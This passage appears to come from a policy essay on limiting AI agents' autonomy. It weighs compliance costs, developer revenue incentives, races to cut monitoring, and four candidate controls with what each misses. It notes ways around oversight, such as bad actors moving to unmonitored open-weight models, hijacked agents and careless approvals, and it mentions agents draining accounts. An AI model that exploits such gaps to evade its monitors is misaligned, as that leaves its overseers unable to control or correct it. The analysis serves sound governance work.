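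Compliance costs would favour large builders as well. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposed laws would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks was talking about rules for model developers, but fixed costs would affect agent builders in the same way. If a review costs $10,000, a bookkeeping company with 1,000 customers pays $10 per customer, while a workshop that assembled its own agent on a visual canvas pays the full $10,000 and would probably give up.

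Strict limits could also drive builders to open-weight models. Take 100 agents that each cause $100 of expected harm a year, or $10,000 in total. Suppose a new limit cuts the harm from each agent that stays by 30%, while the harm from each one that leaves doubles because the developer no longer monitors it. These numbers are invented:

| Agents that leave | Harm from those that stay | Harm from those that leave | Total |
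|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × $70 = $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| 10 | 90 × $70 = $6,300 | 10 × $200 = $2,000 | $8,300 |
| 30 | 70 × $70 = $4,900 | 30 × $200 = $6,000 | $10,900 |

The limit no longer does more good than harm once about 23 agents leave. An honest builder may well stay, because running its own model takes equipment and staff, but the fraud ring has more reason to leave. The limit may therefore look effective in the developer's records even though the developer can no longer see the worst users.

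### What developers earn and what rivals do

Developers that charge by the amount of text bring in more revenue when agents run longer, though not always more profit. The effect is stronger with a harness like Codex's, which resends the whole conversation with every request. These developers earn nothing while an agent waits all night for approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users already spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Under a fixed-price subscription, the incentive is reversed because each extra hour costs the developer money.

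Safeguards also cost money. Shavit and colleagues note that having the same model check everything an agent writes could double the cost of running the agent, so a builder could undercut its rivals by monitoring less. They also describe software companies that adopt an unreliable programming agent because each fears its competitors already have. They all end up with insecure code, although each would have preferred to go slower.

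Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and wants companies to coordinate so that cautious ones don't lose their commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

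Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that competition can also spread good practice. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in it. He adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's record, and most of it concerns hiring and model training, so it gives little idea of what would happen to a developer that was the only one to restrict customers' agents.

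In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues observed that technology companies had held back agents that could buy things on their own, because such an agent could drain a bank account. At the time, OpenAI had its Operator agent refuse all banking transactions, but now leaves users to monitor what their agents buy. The change could be due to more reliable models, pressure from rivals, or both.

Some customers want limits even if developers don't impose them. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that firms are restricting agents' autonomy because they fear agents going rogue. A developer that offers good controls might win these firms' business. But they will mainly pay to prevent their own losses, not harm to outsiders such as the timber supplier and the fraud ring's victims.

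### Four possible limits

| Limit | Who could enforce it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on autonomy, such as L4 | The builder, or an auditor with access to the harness; the developer only where it runs the harness | Dangerous permissions; approvals that nobody thinks about |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The builder, or the bank or other service that carries out the action | Careless approvals; harm that builds up through small steps |
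| Review of high-risk agents before launch | The developer, by withholding access; a regulator | Later changes; applicants who lie |
| Limits based on a model's tested abilities | The developer | Ordinary mistakes by weaker models with wide permissions |

To enforce a cap on autonomy, someone has to measure it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without starting the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test. But the customer who builds the agent holds that code, so the developer usually couldn't check the score. Even a correct score might not reflect how much harm an agent could do. A cap at L4 would ban an unsupervised agent that only adds up invoices, but allow one that can redirect payments as long as someone clicks "approve".

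Requiring approval for irreversible actions fits the danger better. It would rarely interrupt people overall, because fewer than one in 100 tool calls in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible. It would interrupt the workshop more often, because the workshop pays ten invoices a day, each with a payment and an emailed receipt. The builder could exempt receipts sent to known addresses and group the payments into one list for approval. Someone also has to decide what counts as irreversible, which is hard for payments because the chance of recovering one depends on who received it.

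The bank is better placed than the developer to enforce this limit, because it can withhold the money until the bookkeeper confirms on a separate device, whichever model the agent uses. This is the only limit in the table that would still work against a hijacked agent running on a downloaded model.

Prior review would partly revive the system OpenAI gave up in 2022, but only for agents with serious powers. A reviewer could have noticed that the invoice agent reads strangers' emails and can edit bank details. But if the builder added the editing tool a month later, the review would be out of date. Anthropic's study gives a broader reason to doubt prior review, because how much an agent does alone depends on the model, the product and the user together, so no test before launch can fully describe it. Reviews would work best if builders had to get a new one whenever they added a powerful tool.

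Developers already base some restrictions on what a model can do, including in their access programmes for security work. OpenAI (2026) says it uses its Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks. VandeHei and Allen report that its leaders now want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. The developer can enforce such limits on its own servers because it runs the tests and controls access. But it tests for severe dangers, and an agent can empty a small firm's account without rare abilities, just as the false murder tip came from one of Anthropic's smallest models.
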